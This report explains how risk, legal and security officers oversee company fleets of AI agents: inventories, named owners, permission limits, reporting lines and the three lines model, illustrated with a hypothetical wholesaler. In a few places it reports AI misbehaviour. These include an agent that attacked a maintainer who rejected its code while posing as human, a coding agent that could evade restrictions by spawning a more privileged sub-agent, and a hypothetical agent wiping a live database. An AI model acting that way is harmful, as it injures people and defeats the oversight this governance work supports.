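# How senior officers oversee fleets of AI agents: reporting lines, reports and the comparison with managing staff

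## What an agent fleet is and which officers oversee it

An AI agent is a computer system that uses a large language model, like those behind ChatGPT or Claude, to work through a task in many steps with little human attention to each one. Companies now use agents for accounting, coding and customer enquiries, and some large companies have authorised hundreds. An organisation's agent fleet is all the agents that act for it. The officers who answer for the company's risks, legal position and security cannot watch a fleet at work, so they depend on records, other people's reports and limits they set beforehand. They depend on the same things with human staff, but agents work faster, and a company can start a hundred more in minutes.

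An AI system is an agent if it works in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for the Australian government, breaks the loop into steps: the system plans how to make progress, acts through the tools available to it, observes the outcome and starts again. The language model does the planning. Software around the model, called the harness, turns the model's text into actions (a database query, a payment instruction, an email) and feeds the results back to the model. A company can also put an approval checkpoint in the harness, where the loop waits for a person. A chatbot that drafts one answer to one question has no loop, so it is not an agent in this sense. "Plan" here refers to output that would look like planning if a person had produced it, whether or not the model has understanding or intent.

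### An example company

A hypothetical building-supplies wholesaler with 2,000 staff runs three agents. The invoice agent compares each supplier's invoice with the purchase order and the delivery note. If the documents agree and the sum is under $5,000, the agent releases the payment. Otherwise, the invoice goes to a clerk. The customer agent answers emails and chat messages about orders and returns. It follows a handbook and can look up customer records. The coding agent writes and tests changes to the wholesaler's own software when an engineer asks for them.

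On a busy morning the wholesaler might have 30 copies of the invoice agent working on different invoices, 150 copies of the customer agent in different conversations and 20 copies of the coding agent. Each running copy is an instance, with its own task and its own context, meaning the instructions, documents and results available to the model. So the wholesaler has three agents and 200 instances, and its officers need to know both numbers. A mistake in the invoice agent's instructions affects all 30 copies, and the remedy is to withdraw the agent. If a forged invoice misleads one copy, the other 29 may be unaffected, and the remedy is to stop that instance and recheck its work.

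The fleet includes all the AI agents that the wholesaler runs or has authorised to act for it, whoever built them. Examples are an agent built into purchased accounting software and one that a sales manager set up on a company account without asking anybody.

Real fleets can be much larger. At Cisco, the networking equipment maker, employees may build their own agents, but a central team has to approve them. Kell reports in *AI agents are going rogue* (2026) that the team had authorised about 700 by September 2026. About 90,000 employees have access to the company's agent platform, and Cisco reported 50% daily use within two weeks of the launch, so tens of thousands of agent instances probably run in a single day. Cisco also refuses to authorise agents sold by outside vendors, because it wants to see and control the whole fleet.

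### How firms use agents in 2026

Most companies are more cautious with agents than the talk about them suggests. Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent start-ups in mid-2026 and found two common patterns. In one, agents write code, do research or arrange schedules for the company's own staff. Companies accept this because a person can review the output, or a program can test it if it is code, and because the result matters more than how the agent got there. In the other, agents deal with outsiders under tight restrictions. They turn submitted documents into structured data, or they answer customers by following a fixed procedure and refuse when they find no relevant source.

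Few of these companies deliberately connect their agents. A customer-service system may have a router that passes a query and the whole conversation to a specialist agent, but this is a single hand-off, and often only one agent is active at a time. Coding is the exception, because commercial coding agents start worker agents to handle parts of a job in parallel. Agents can also affect one another without anyone planning it, since two employees' assistants may edit the same document or calendar. The consultation covered a selection of firms and produced no percentages, so it is better evidence of how companies use agents than of how common each use is.

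The best count of firms using agents comes from British finance. The sector's regulators, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), published a survey on 26 October 2026. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 80% of the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire had deployed agents, and another 14% planned to within a year. Agents supported decisions at 80% of firms, but only 46% had agents that carry out actions within predefined rules, 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Agents sent automated customer communications at 16% of the firms. Including plans for the coming year, no more than 9% expected to let agents initiate payments, execute trades or approve customer outcomes. The wholesaler, whose invoice agent pays small bills on its own, therefore gives its agent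 more freedom than nearly all of these firms do.

These figures describe the firms that took part, not the whole sector, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). A few big firms also strongly influence the results of the wider survey of 196 respondents. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) notes that the top ten accounted for 43% of all reported AI systems.

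Outside finance, agents are much rarer, at least in smaller companies. *AI is gaining ground in French firms* (Genre and Parpais, 2026) reports a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 firms in early 2026. Of firms with 20 or more employees, 67% used generative AI. A quarter of those used tools in a category that covers both AI agents and coding tools, so at most about one firm in six used agents. In the United States, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI of any kind in a business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, the share was 50% to 60%.

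Consultancies report bolder use. In *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey by Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026), 40% of respondents at organisations with over $1 billion in revenue were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier; at smaller organisations the figure stayed at 22%. In EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026), 41% of 1,754 senior leaders in business and government said their organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions, and 21% said they let agents initiate financial transactions. These results are hard to reconcile with the British regulators' 9%, though EY asked leaders across many industries, and regulated financial firms have particular reasons to keep agents away from payments. EY also sells advice on such matters. The regulators' count is the safer guide for a bank or an insurer,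 but the true figure for unregulated wholesalers could lie anywhere between the regulators' and EY's.

### What each officer is responsible for

Three senior officers deal most with a fleet's failures. Companies divide responsibilities among them differently. Many companies outside finance have no chief risk officer, so the chief financial officer or the general counsel usually does that job.

The chief risk officer tracks what could go wrong across the company. This officer proposes to the board how much risk the company should accept, turns the board's decision into limits and checks that departments stay within them. The invoice agent's $5,000 ceiling is one such limit.

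The chief legal officer, or general counsel, advises the company on its legal obligations and its contracts, including the contract with the agent's supplier. After an accident, this officer works out whether the company must tell a regulator or its customers, makes sure staff preserve the evidence, and handles any claims.

The chief information security officer protects systems and data. The job includes controlling what each person and program can access, logging what they do, detecting intruders and handling the technical response to incidents. An agent needs credentials, as an employee needs a login, and the officer's staff normally issue them or set the rules for issuing them.

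Suppose the wholesaler has three accidents. A fraudster copies a real supplier's invoice, changes the bank account, and the invoice agent pays it. A customer asks about a late delivery, and the customer agent replies with another customer's address and order history. An engineer asks the coding agent to clear out a test database, and it empties the live one. The table sets out what a board or regulator might hold against each officer, but not whether any of it would amount to legal liability.

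| Accident | Chief risk officer | Chief legal officer | Chief information security officer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The invoice agent pays a false invoice | Set the payment ceiling without asking how often the matching goes wrong | Agreed to a supplier contract that leaves the wholesaler with the whole loss | Let the agent pay into a new bank account without a second check |
| The customer agent leaks customer data | Let the agent go live before anyone had tested it for leaks | Missed the deadline for telling the regulator or the customers | Gave the agent access to every customer's file when it needed one at a time |
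| The coding agent deletes records | Never asked what the agent could destroy | Failed to warn engineers that the law required the company to keep those records | Issued credentials that opened the live database, or never tested the backups |

Some of these charges are fairer than others. If the fraudster had taken over the supplier's mailbox and the new account had been confirmed from it, a second check might have failed too, and the security chief would have a decent defence. In all three cases, the head of the department that runs the agent would probably face questions earlier than any of the three officers. Many companies also name an owner for each agent.

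A company cannot avoid responsibility by blaming its agent. Legal 500 describes a joint statement on personal agents, dated 30 October 2026, in which four British regulators say that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the responsibility of the organisation that deploys it. Guidance on customer-facing agents from the Competition and Markets Authority, one of the four, adds that using an outside supplier does not transfer responsibility for what the agent does. Joe Atkinson, who leads AI at the consultancy PwC, told Kell that "the agent made me do it" would be no defence, morally or legally. These statements cover the company's responsibility to outsiders, but not which person inside it should have acted.

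### Monitoring, supervision and executive oversight

People often use "oversight" for three different activities, and a company can have one of them without the others.

Monitoring means recording what agents do and having a person or a program check the records. Supervision means directing one agent's work by giving it tasks, approving or refusing its steps, and correcting its instructions. Executive oversight means making sure monitoring and supervision work, setting the limits within which agents operate, and acting when any of this fails.

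In the case of the false invoice, a monitoring program raises a flag because the bank account on the invoice doesn't match the one on file. The accounts manager, who supervises the invoice agent, opens the flag and blocks the payment. The chief risk officer instead asks how many flags the program raised last month, how many the manager opened, and whether anyone has ever tested the program with a fake invoice. If the answers are poor, the officer cuts the ceiling from $5,000 to $500 or suspends the agent.

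The confusion over terms comes partly from the literature. Reid and colleagues define oversight as keeping agent activity visible so that the people responsible for operations can interpret it and intervene. This definition sensibly covers both monitoring and supervision, but it leaves out an executive who asks whether either one works.

This confusion has practical consequences, because it is easier to write policies than to monitor systems. DIGIT reports that 94% of the firms that fully answered the British survey had firm-wide policies, principles or standards for AI in general, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring of their AI systems, and about the same share reported periodic reviews. EY found a similar level of monitoring for agents specifically, with 52% of organisations applying live monitoring to most or all of their agents, while 65% say they can halt an agent or revoke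 its access at once. A company that has a policy and can stop its agents, but doesn't monitor them, has to rely on customers or suppliers to tell it when to intervene.

Officers also make the opposite mistake. A security chief who spends the day reading individual alerts is monitoring, so someone else has to assess whether the alerts are any good.

### The three lines model

Large companies already have a standard way to divide such work, the three lines model of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), whose current version dates from 8 July 2026 according to the IIA's *Statements of Position*. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) summarises it. The first line is management and operations, which own the risks of what they do and run the everyday controls. The second line is the specialist risk functions, which advise, monitor and challenge the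 first line and need enough separation from it to notice what it misses. The third line is internal audit, which gives independent assurance that the first two lines work. It takes no management decisions and reports functionally to the board so that managers cannot pressure it. At the wholesaler, the finance department runs the invoice agent, the chief risk officer's staff set and enforce the payment ceiling, and the internal auditors test whether payments above the ceiling ever get through.

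The three officers fit this scheme less neatly than an organisation chart suggests. Radical Compliance's *IIA Unveils New Three Lines Model*, describing the version that the IIA dropped in 2020, lists legal and IT security in the second line. But the security chief's staff often issue agents' credentials and run the logging system, which is first-line work. When they then judge whether the credentials were too broad, they are reviewing their own decisions. Similarly, if the legal department uses an agent to review contracts, it is the first line for that agent, and somebody else has to challenge it. Internal audit can also take on work outside its own line, and the IIA asks for safeguards whenever the head of audit takes on second-line duties.

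## Who answers for each agent

Suppose the wholesaler's invoice agent pays a forged invoice. The agent and the forger caused the loss. A clerk was responsible for phoning the supplier to confirm its new bank account, but didn't do it. The accounts manager, who runs the agent, is accountable to the finance director, who can ask why the agent could pay into an unconfirmed account and can withhold a bonus or impose a heavier penalty if the answer is poor.

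Accountability requires somebody who must answer and somebody entitled to ask. It differs from doing a task, which a company can divide among any number of people, and from causing an outcome, which something other than a person can do. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) uses the scholar Mark Bovens's definition, in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can question and judge the actor, and the actor may face consequences. The forum may be a manager, a board, a regulator or a court. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) gives nearly the same definition but adds that the two sides must be able to discuss the information the actor provides.

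### Why an AI agent cannot be accountable

An AI agent can meet the part of this definition about explaining and discussing its actions, but the part about consequences is harder to meet. If the accounts manager asks the invoice agent why it made a payment, the model will write an explanation and discuss it, although the explanation may not match what caused the payment.

Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, explain why punishing an AI agent gives no assurance about what it will do next. They write about public offices, but the argument applies equally to companies. Penalties keep officials in line because people dependably dislike losing rank, money or liberty, and nobody can switch that dislike off. A designer can build an AI system that responds to penalties, but an operator or an intruder can just as easily remove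 that response or delete the system's memory of the penalty. The agent also owns nothing it could use to compensate a supplier.

The philosophers Floridi and Sanders proposed forms of censure that do work on software: monitoring and modifying it, disconnecting it, or deleting it. Schmitz and Bryson reply that these are ordinary security take-downs, and that swatting a fly doesn't hold the fly responsible. The wholesaler should lower a faulty agent's payment limit, but that is a repair, and somebody still has to explain why the limit was so high.

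*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) takes the opposite view. Where an agent can do serious harm, it argues, outsiders and the state need ways to hold accountable the AI itself or an entity tied to it, such as its owner if they can find one. The argument is strongest when nobody can find the owner. Nguyen and colleagues describe an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, that submitted a code change to matplotlib, a popular programming library. After a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on them. Its accounts passed for a human's, and for over a week nobody could identify an operator to question.

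A company can prevent this inside its own fleet without creating a new kind of legal person. Nguyen and colleagues argue that some arrangements of people, systems and institutions make accountability impossible, whereas Schmitz and Bryson blame design decisions. But Nguyen and colleagues accept that accountability can become possible once the arrangement changes, and a company controls most of its own arrangements. It can refuse to run an agent until somebody has agreed to answer for it. Calling agents "employees" may make it less clear that a person must answer for them, and researchers have run an experiment on agents labelled that way.

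### How Singapore's framework divides the work

In January 2026 Singapore launched non-binding guidance for companies that deploy agents. The digital ministry (MDDI) described it in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) as the world's first comprehensive guide of its kind. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which wrote it, published version 1.5 in May after comments from more than 60 companies. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) starts from the principle that organisations and the people overseeing agents remain accountable for what the agents do. It then gives an example, which companies can adapt, of how to divide the work among four groups inside a company.

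The key decision makers, who are board members, executives and department heads, set the goals for using agents, decide which uses to permit and which data agents may reach, and decide how to manage risk, including how staff escalate problems. Product teams put these decisions into practice by designing the agent, testing it before launch, monitoring it afterwards and teaching people to use it responsibly. Cybersecurity teams, in which IMDA includes the chief security officer, set the minimum safeguards that product teams must build in, and regularly attack the agents to find weaknesses. Users attend the training, follow the usage policies and report faults promptly.

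At the wholesaler, the directors would decide that an agent may pay invoices, the software team would build and test it, the security staff would try to fool it with forgeries, and the clerks would report payments that looked wrong. If a forgery still got through, each group could blame another. The directors could say they approved an agent that had passed its tests, the software team that it built what the directors asked for, and the security staff that they had never seen a forgery like this one. IMDA's division covers who does each task, but not who answers for the invoice agent as a whole.

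One of the framework's case studies comes closer. PwC Singapore uses three agents to draft research sections for internal reports. A "use case owner" confirms that the business needs the system and remains accountable for its responsible use and human oversight. A technology risk team advises on controls, a development team builds and monitors the agents, and specialists check each draft before anyone relies on it. PwC does not describe any accident that tested this arrangement.

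### What an inventory entry contains

An agent's named owner answers for its actions, permissions and limits, and should be listed in the company's inventory of agents. Legal 500's *Governing The Agents We Build And Defending Against The Ones We Don’t* (2026), an account of a discussion among general counsels hosted by the law firm Foley, recommends that every agent have a named human owner, written limits on its authority, a record of which systems it can reach, and a set point where it must stop and hand the matter to a person. It compares this with the authority to sign contracts, which companies grant to particular people up to set amounts.

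EY would also define each agent's purpose and identity. The model and its supplier belong in the entry too, because a supplier can replace the model inside an agent, and IMDA advises companies to carry out a new review when that happens. The wholesaler's entry for the invoice agent might look like this.

| Field | Entry | Why an officer needs it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Named owner | The accounts manager, by name and post | Somebody must explain the agent's actions and be able to stop it |
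| Purpose | Pay supplier invoices that match an order and a delivery note | Any other use needs a new approval |
| Systems reached | Orders, delivery notes and supplier list (read only); payment system | These are what a hijacked agent could misuse |
| Spending and action limits | $5,000 an invoice and $200,000 a day across all instances; no changes to bank details | The limits cap the loss |
| Stopping point | Documents disagree, the sum is too high or the bank account is new | A clerk takes over here |
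| Model and supplier | Model version, its developer and the seller of the harness | If a model proves faulty, the officer can find every agent that uses it |
| Last review | 14 September 2026 | An old date means that nobody has rechecked the limits |

The daily total matters because a ceiling on each invoice doesn't limit the number of invoices. A forger who got 100 invoices for $4,900 each past the matching would collect $490,000. One entry covers all 30 running copies of the agent, and the logs record which copy took each action.

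Most of the general counsels recognised that an inventory of AI agents is "challenging (impossible?)" to create, because it has to include agents inside suppliers' products and agents that enthusiastic employees built without review.

Surveys suggest the same, though most of the organisations that paid for them sell a remedy. Token Security, which sells tools for managing software identities, commissioned Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026). The survey had 418 respondents, according to the trade site The Paypers. It found that 68% of their organisations reported high confidence that they could see their agents, yet 82% had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year. If both figures cover the same organisations, at least half were confident despite having discovered such agents. The 82% figure is partly good news, because a company has to search for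 unknown agents to find them.

About 21% of organisations didn't know whether employees were using unsanctioned agents, according to *The State of AI 2026*, an Osterman Research survey of 750 enterprise leaders commissioned by AvePoint, which sells data governance software. In a report by Veeam, a data backup company, chief executives were far more confident than security and IT chiefs that their company had a complete picture of its AI systems (Help Net Security, *Only 7% of companies are ready for the AI agents they deployed*, 2026). IBM (2026), which sells AI governance software, surveyed 2,000 technology executives, and 70% said that teams were deploying technology faster than the IT department could track. In a poll that EY paid for, 500 leaders at large American technology companies reported that 52% of department-level AI projects lacked formal approval or oversight (EY, *autonomous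 AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind*, 2026).

The exact percentages deserve little weight, given who sponsored the surveys and how their questions differed. The disagreement between chief executives and their security chiefs is more useful. The security chiefs are better placed to know, so a board that is told the inventory is complete should ask who checked it.

Credentials are the most practical place to start, since an agent can do little in a company's systems without them. IMDA recommends that one central system issue every agent's identity and keep track of it. Giving an agent access then also adds it to the list of agents. The list will still miss an agent that works through an employee's own login, so security staff also have to look for accounts that behave like software.

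### Delegated authority

A company that lets an agent act for it delegates authority to the agent, and that authority can reach people who weren't meant to have it. IMDA's rule of thumb is that users shouldn't be able to give an agent permissions they lack themselves. For example, a clerk who can't open the payroll shouldn't be able to read it by asking an agent. IMDA also recommends giving the agent only the access its task requires, for a limited time, and recording each delegation.

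The same logic applies when one agent creates another. The new agent, or sub-agent, should receive no more permission than the agent that created it, and usually less. If the coding agent may edit the test database but not the live one, for example, it could get around that restriction by starting a sub-agent with access to the live database. IMDA doesn't state this rule for sub-agents, which it lists as an unsolved problem because current identity systems mostly assume a single user with fixed permissions.

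Even if no sub-agent may have a higher spending limit than the agent that created it, their combined spending can exceed that limit. An agent with a $5,000 limit could create ten sub-agents with limits of $5,000 each, which together could spend $50,000. The sub-agents' limits, plus whatever the first agent keeps for itself, must therefore add up to no more than the first agent's own limit.

Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, sets an overall limit of this kind for its payroll agent, according to a case study in IMDA's framework. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues an authorisation that specifies which employee records the agent may use and caps the combined bank transfer at base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware checks every action against the authorisation and blocks anything outside it, so the limit holds even if somebody tricks the model. Terminal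 3 sells such technology, but organisations can apply the same principle without its product.

The security vendor Cequence and the research firm EMA found that only 34% of organisations check an agent's authorisation when it attempts an action, as reported in Global Security Mag's *94% of Enterprises Trust Their AI Agents Aren't Over-Provisioned*. Most of the others review policies periodically, or set permissions once and never review them.

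### Four cases that test the one-owner rule

The coding agent may start 20 sub-agents for one job and finish with them ten minutes later. Nobody can appoint 20 owners in that time. Practitioners quoted in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) fear agents "tasking themselves indefinitely" with no clear human owner to stop them. The simplest solution is for the coding agent's owner to own everything it starts. IMDA lets a company link an agent's identity to a supervising agent, which is fine as long as the chain ends with a person. For one owner to be enough, the inventory entry should also cap the number of sub-agents, their credentials should expire with the job, and any sub-agent meant to keep running should have its own entry.

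It works less well for the agent inside the wholesaler's accounting software. The supplier chooses the model and may change it overnight, though the finance director can still decide whether to use the agent, what data it reaches and when to switch it off. IMDA advises companies to settle the supplier's obligations in the contract and to ask for activity logs and a separate identity for each agent. If the supplier can't provide these, the company should restrict the agent's use or consider another product. The drug company MSD confines agents in purchased software to that software by default, so that they can't act freely across its other systems. Cisco avoids the problem by not authorising outside vendors' agents at all. An owner at the wholesaler would answer for how the company uses the agent, while the supplier would answer, through the contract, for how it works. The agent should have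 narrower permissions because this owner has less control over it.

When the sales manager who set up an agent resigns, the inventory still lists the manager as its owner and the agent still has its login. In the Token Security survey, 21% of organisations had a formal process for retiring agents, and 19% were highly confident that they retired them fully. Cequence and EMA found that companies had paused or abandoned 31% of their agent pilots, many of which still had working credentials. Giving each agent a named owner therefore works only if somebody keeps the record up to date. Companies already close the email accounts of people who leave, and the same procedure should list the agents they own. A successor should review each agent before accepting it, and the security staff should suspend any agent that nobody has accepted by the leaver's last day.

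Responsibility is hardest to assign when two agents cause a loss together and both worked as designed. IMDA gives the example of a customer support agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly, while a revenue protection agent blocks refunds above a threshold. Suppose the wholesaler had two such agents, one under customer service and the other under finance. The support agent promises a builder a $3,000 refund for spoiled cement, the finance agent blocks the payment, and the builder takes an $80,000 order elsewhere. Each owner can prove that their agent followed its instructions.

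Assigning one owner to each agent doesn't settle who is responsible here, because the fault lies in the connection between the agents. Somebody has to own the refund process as a whole, as PwC's use case owner answers for three agents together. If nobody planned the connection, the lowest-ranking manager with authority over both departments should answer for it, because only that manager could have made the refund policy and the threshold agree. Each agent's inventory entry should therefore list the other agents that rely on its output. IMDA recommends testing agents together as well as individually.

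Making both owners jointly accountable would be simpler, but each might wait for the other to act. In Veeam's report, executives were less confident of spotting a misbehaving agent when several groups shared responsibility without a clear lead. This is weak support, because the finding concerns executives' confidence rather than how often they spot such agents, and nobody has tested whether a process owner prevents such losses.

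### The scapegoat objection

A named owner may be little more than somebody to blame. Schmitz and Bryson cite the researcher Madeleine Elish's term for this, the "moral crumple zone", in which a person takes the blame for a system they couldn't control, much as the front of a car takes the force of a crash. Nguyen and colleagues call responsibility nominal when the person who formally holds it has no authority to intervene. Their evidence is thin, consisting of three passages in the literature they analysed and three in their 27 interviews with AI professionals. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), which concerns small and medium-sized companies, holds that an agent may prepare an invoice check but the finance department owns the payment. It also warns against turning employees into "liability buffers for poorly designed systems".

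Senior staff share this worry. In IBM's survey, two-thirds of chief information and technology officers said their companies held them accountable for AI systems they didn't fully control.

An agent's owner should have the power to narrow its permissions, lower its limits and stop it. Under EY's criteria for effective oversight, the owner also needs attention, information, capability and a tested procedure for exceptions to use that power well. Many companies don't yet meet these conditions. In EY's poll of technology companies, only half of the leaders said that the people in charge of AI governance could halt an important project on their own authority when it failed safety or ethical standards. Another 42% said that a halt would need the board or the chief executive. An accounts manager who owns an agent is unlikely to have more freedom to act than a head of AI governance.

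The wholesaler can check that its inventory names the right person by asking whether the accounts manager could stop the invoice agent on a Friday night without asking anyone, and without facing consequences for the late payments that follow. If not, the entry should name whoever can, even if that is the finance director.

Even a powerful owner can't stop a payment that takes two seconds. If the agent stayed within a $5,000 ceiling that the chief risk officer set over the manager's objections, the risk officer should answer for the ceiling. The owner should answer for what the owner could change, such as a list of approved suppliers that was a year out of date. A written record of who set each limit, and who objected, protects the owner better than the title of owner does. Whether either is also legally liable is a separate matter for company law.

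## Which officer the oversight staff report to

An agent's owner is often the first to learn that something is wrong with it. Suppose the accounts manager checks 100 of the 2,000 payments that the invoice agent released in October and finds three that the agent should have sent to a clerk because the delivery note didn't match the invoice. If the sample is typical, the agent released about 60 such payments that month, worth about $90,000 at an average of $1,500 each. Because the sample is small, the true number could plausibly be from 12 to 170.

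The suppliers may have delivered the goods and only got the paperwork wrong, so this isn't an emergency. But the finance director has promised the board large savings from the agent, and in December the directors will vote on raising its ceiling from $5,000 to $20,000. They ought to hear about the three payments before they vote.

A company's reporting lines are the routes by which information and accountability pass from one post to a more senior one. The accounts manager reports to the finance director, but the oversight staff may report to somebody else. These staff monitor the agents, check what the agents' owners say about them and write the reports that senior officers read. Their findings may also go to one person while another decides their pay and promotion. An analyst who is allowed to write to the board, but whose bonus depends on the finance director, will hesitate to report problems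 with the finance department's payments.

Companies can place the oversight staff in four main ways.

| Arrangement | Whom the oversight staff report to | Route of the bad news to the board |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One executive for AI risk | That executive | Accounts manager, AI risk executive, board |
| Security chief in the lead | The chief information security officer | Accounts manager, security staff, security chief, often the chief information officer, board |
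| Split duties with a joint committee | The risk, legal and security chiefs, each for their own staff | Accounts manager, one of the three departments, joint committee, chief executive, board |
| Full three lines model | The chief risk officer, while internal auditors report to the board | Separate routes through the finance director, the chief risk officer and internal audit |

### One executive for AI risk

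Ryan Whelan, who heads cyber intelligence at the consultancy Accenture, called in August 2026 for every company to make a single executive responsible for AI risk (*Every Company Now Needs An AI Risk Officer*, Alspach, 2026). Whelan suggests that boards ask whether somebody examines the risk of new AI systems every day and regularly discusses it with the board. The security chief or another executive could do the job, provided the appointment is formal and the board and the other executives fully support it. Whelan offers no figures, and Accenture sells advice on such matters. A few AI developers already have a comparable post, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer.

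With one executive in charge, the accounts manager knows where to send the finding, and the executive can't claim that another department was dealing with it. This should prevent most delays. But if the executive decides that three payments are too few to trouble the board with, the board will receive no other report of them. Whelan concedes that the holder of such a post may struggle, since the job is to ask colleagues to slow down, and suggests enlisting the general counsel and the chief risk officer.

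Oversight staff are more tempted to soften bad news if the executive they report to also has targets for introducing agents. *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2014) similarly found that putting a senior executive in charge of a software project may increase misreporting, according to a summary in Working Capital Review. That finding concerns executives who run the work, so it is a stronger argument against having one executive both promote and oversee agents than against having a single overseer.

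### The security chief in the lead

Security staff already issue credentials and collect logs, so they may notice a problem with an agent before its owner does. Deloitte (2026) therefore sees the chief information security officer (CISO) as a natural coordinator, who defines controls and escalation rules for other departments' agents "without becoming the default owner of the business outcome". In Deloitte's survey of 662 senior technology leaders, mostly at organisations with revenue above $1 billion, 49% said their organisation had a CISO, up from 31% in 2023. So about half of these organisations would have to create the post before they could give it this role.

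This arrangement would work badly for the three payments because they don't look like a security problem. Nobody broke in, no data leaked, and the agent used only the permissions it had. The security staff could reasonably label the finding a data quality issue and send it back to the finance department, and it would go no further. If they did keep it, it might end up as one line in a board paper about intrusions and software patches. Where the security chief reports to the chief information officer, whose department built the agent, that officer would also see the finding before the board does.

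A security-led arrangement may also leave out the people who would understand why the finding matters. Only 11% of the technology leaders in Deloitte's survey called legal, compliance and risk staff critical to achieving their objectives. Those objectives may have little to do with oversight, but a security chief who shares this view is unlikely to ask the risk department about mismatched delivery notes.

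### Split duties and a joint committee

*Beyond the Black Box* (2026), from IBM's financial regulation consultancy, IBM Promontory, reports that many financial institutions have set up committees or working groups with members from risk, IT, legal, compliance and the business, because agent failures cross departmental boundaries. Each department keeps its own staff and duties, and the committee brings the departments' findings together.

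The accounts manager first has to guess which department to tell. A faulty payment check sounds like something for risk, a defect in purchased software might be for legal, and a possible forgery belongs to security. Each department may assume that another is handling the finding. Even if the manager guesses right, the finding has to wait for the next meeting, which is perhaps a month away and may come after the December vote. The members then have to agree on wording. If the finance director is one of them, "about 60 payments a month bypass the clerks" could easily become "a slightly elevated exception rate".

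A committee makes it harder to suppress the news, because anyone who wants to do so has to persuade the other members. This holds only if any member can take a matter to the board alone. Someone also has to be responsible for each open item between meetings, or the committee will keep discussing the three payments while nobody checks the other 1,900.

### The full three lines model

*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) is the first detailed proposal for using the three lines of defense model at companies that develop AI. Research and product managers would form the first line, and the chief risk officer would be responsible for the risk process as a whole. Schuett advises against dividing ultimate responsibility within the first line among several executives, because this tends to dilute it.

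*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) explains why the board needs internal auditors as well as a chief risk officer. Non-executive directors work part-time and depend on what the executives tell them. The chief risk officer tells them how large the risk is, and the head of internal audit tells them whether they can trust that assessment or should doubt it, for instance, if the method behind it is flawed.

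At the wholesaler, the finance director might report the accounts manager's finding to the chief executive as a 97% success rate. The chief risk officer's staff would examine the same payments, or preferably a sample of their own, and the risk officer would tell the board that about 60 payments a month bypass the clerks. The auditors would later test whether the risk staff's checks catch such payments, so the board would miss the problem only if all three routes failed.

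All three lines could fail for the same reason, though. Schuett reports the criticism that the second line may not realise it sees only what the first line chooses to show it. If the risk staff copy the manager's figures and the auditors read the risk staff's file, all three accounts depend on one spreadsheet. Critics also say that the extra layers are costly, that sharing responsibility among several people leaves nobody really in charge, and that internal audit often intervenes too late.

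An annual audit would come too late for the December vote. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) recommend auditing different things at different intervals, because findings about a model's behaviour go out of date much faster than findings about who may escalate a problem to whom. The wholesaler might test the invoice agent every quarter and review its escalation rules once a year.

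The model's main practical advantage is its familiarity. Schuett cites a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal auditors in 166 countries, in which 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. AI developers were slower to adopt it. According to Schuett, none of the leading developers seemed to have an internal audit function in 2023.

Six technology companies have since signed a similar voluntary agreement, dated 29 September 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). One team runs the controls on advanced models, and a second team and then an external auditor check that they work. All three report to an independent committee of the board. The aim is to stop safety from staying hidden within the engineering department, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord* (2026), though the accord prescribes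 no common testing method. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and they aim to hold the first board committee meetings by 31 January 2027. It is therefore too early to say how well the scheme works.

### The argument for independence

The argument for independent oversight staff is that officers need a source of information that doesn't pass through the teams that deploy agents. Those teams benefit from good news about their agents and choose what goes into their reports, so officers who rely on the reports will tend to get too rosy a picture. There are some good objections to this argument.

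Teams sometimes have a reason to report problems early. The accounts manager, for example, will have to explain any false payments. But the credit for savings comes now, and the blame may come in two years, when somebody else has the job. Evidence from software projects suggests that the incentive to be optimistic is usually stronger. Kelly's *Inconvenient Truths of Project Status Reporting* quotes the MIT article's finding that project managers write biased reports 60% of the time and are more than twice as likely to err towards optimism as towards pessimism. That means over 40% of reports were too optimistic and fewer than 20% too pessimistic.

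MIT Sloan Management Review attributes misreporting to individual character, the climate at work and cultural norms, as well as to incentives. If the finance department punishes people who bring bad news, moving the oversight staff out of the department won't make the accounts manager any more willing to report problems.

It is harder to dispute that whoever writes a report can influence a decision by choosing which figures to include. "97 of 100 payments matched" and "about 60 payments a month bypass the clerks" come from the same sample, and a director who reads only the first will probably vote for the higher ceiling. An agent leaves a fuller record than a clerk, and officers could read the logs themselves. With 200 instances running they won't, so somebody has to choose which figures to show them.

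An independent author also chooses what to include in a report. Risk staff can win a bigger budget by finding problems, and nobody blames them for savings the company never made. Officers therefore do better with two accounts from people with different interests than with one from an independent author. They can be more confident in the points on which the accounts agree and ask about those on which they differ.

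This leaves the objections to a separate route.

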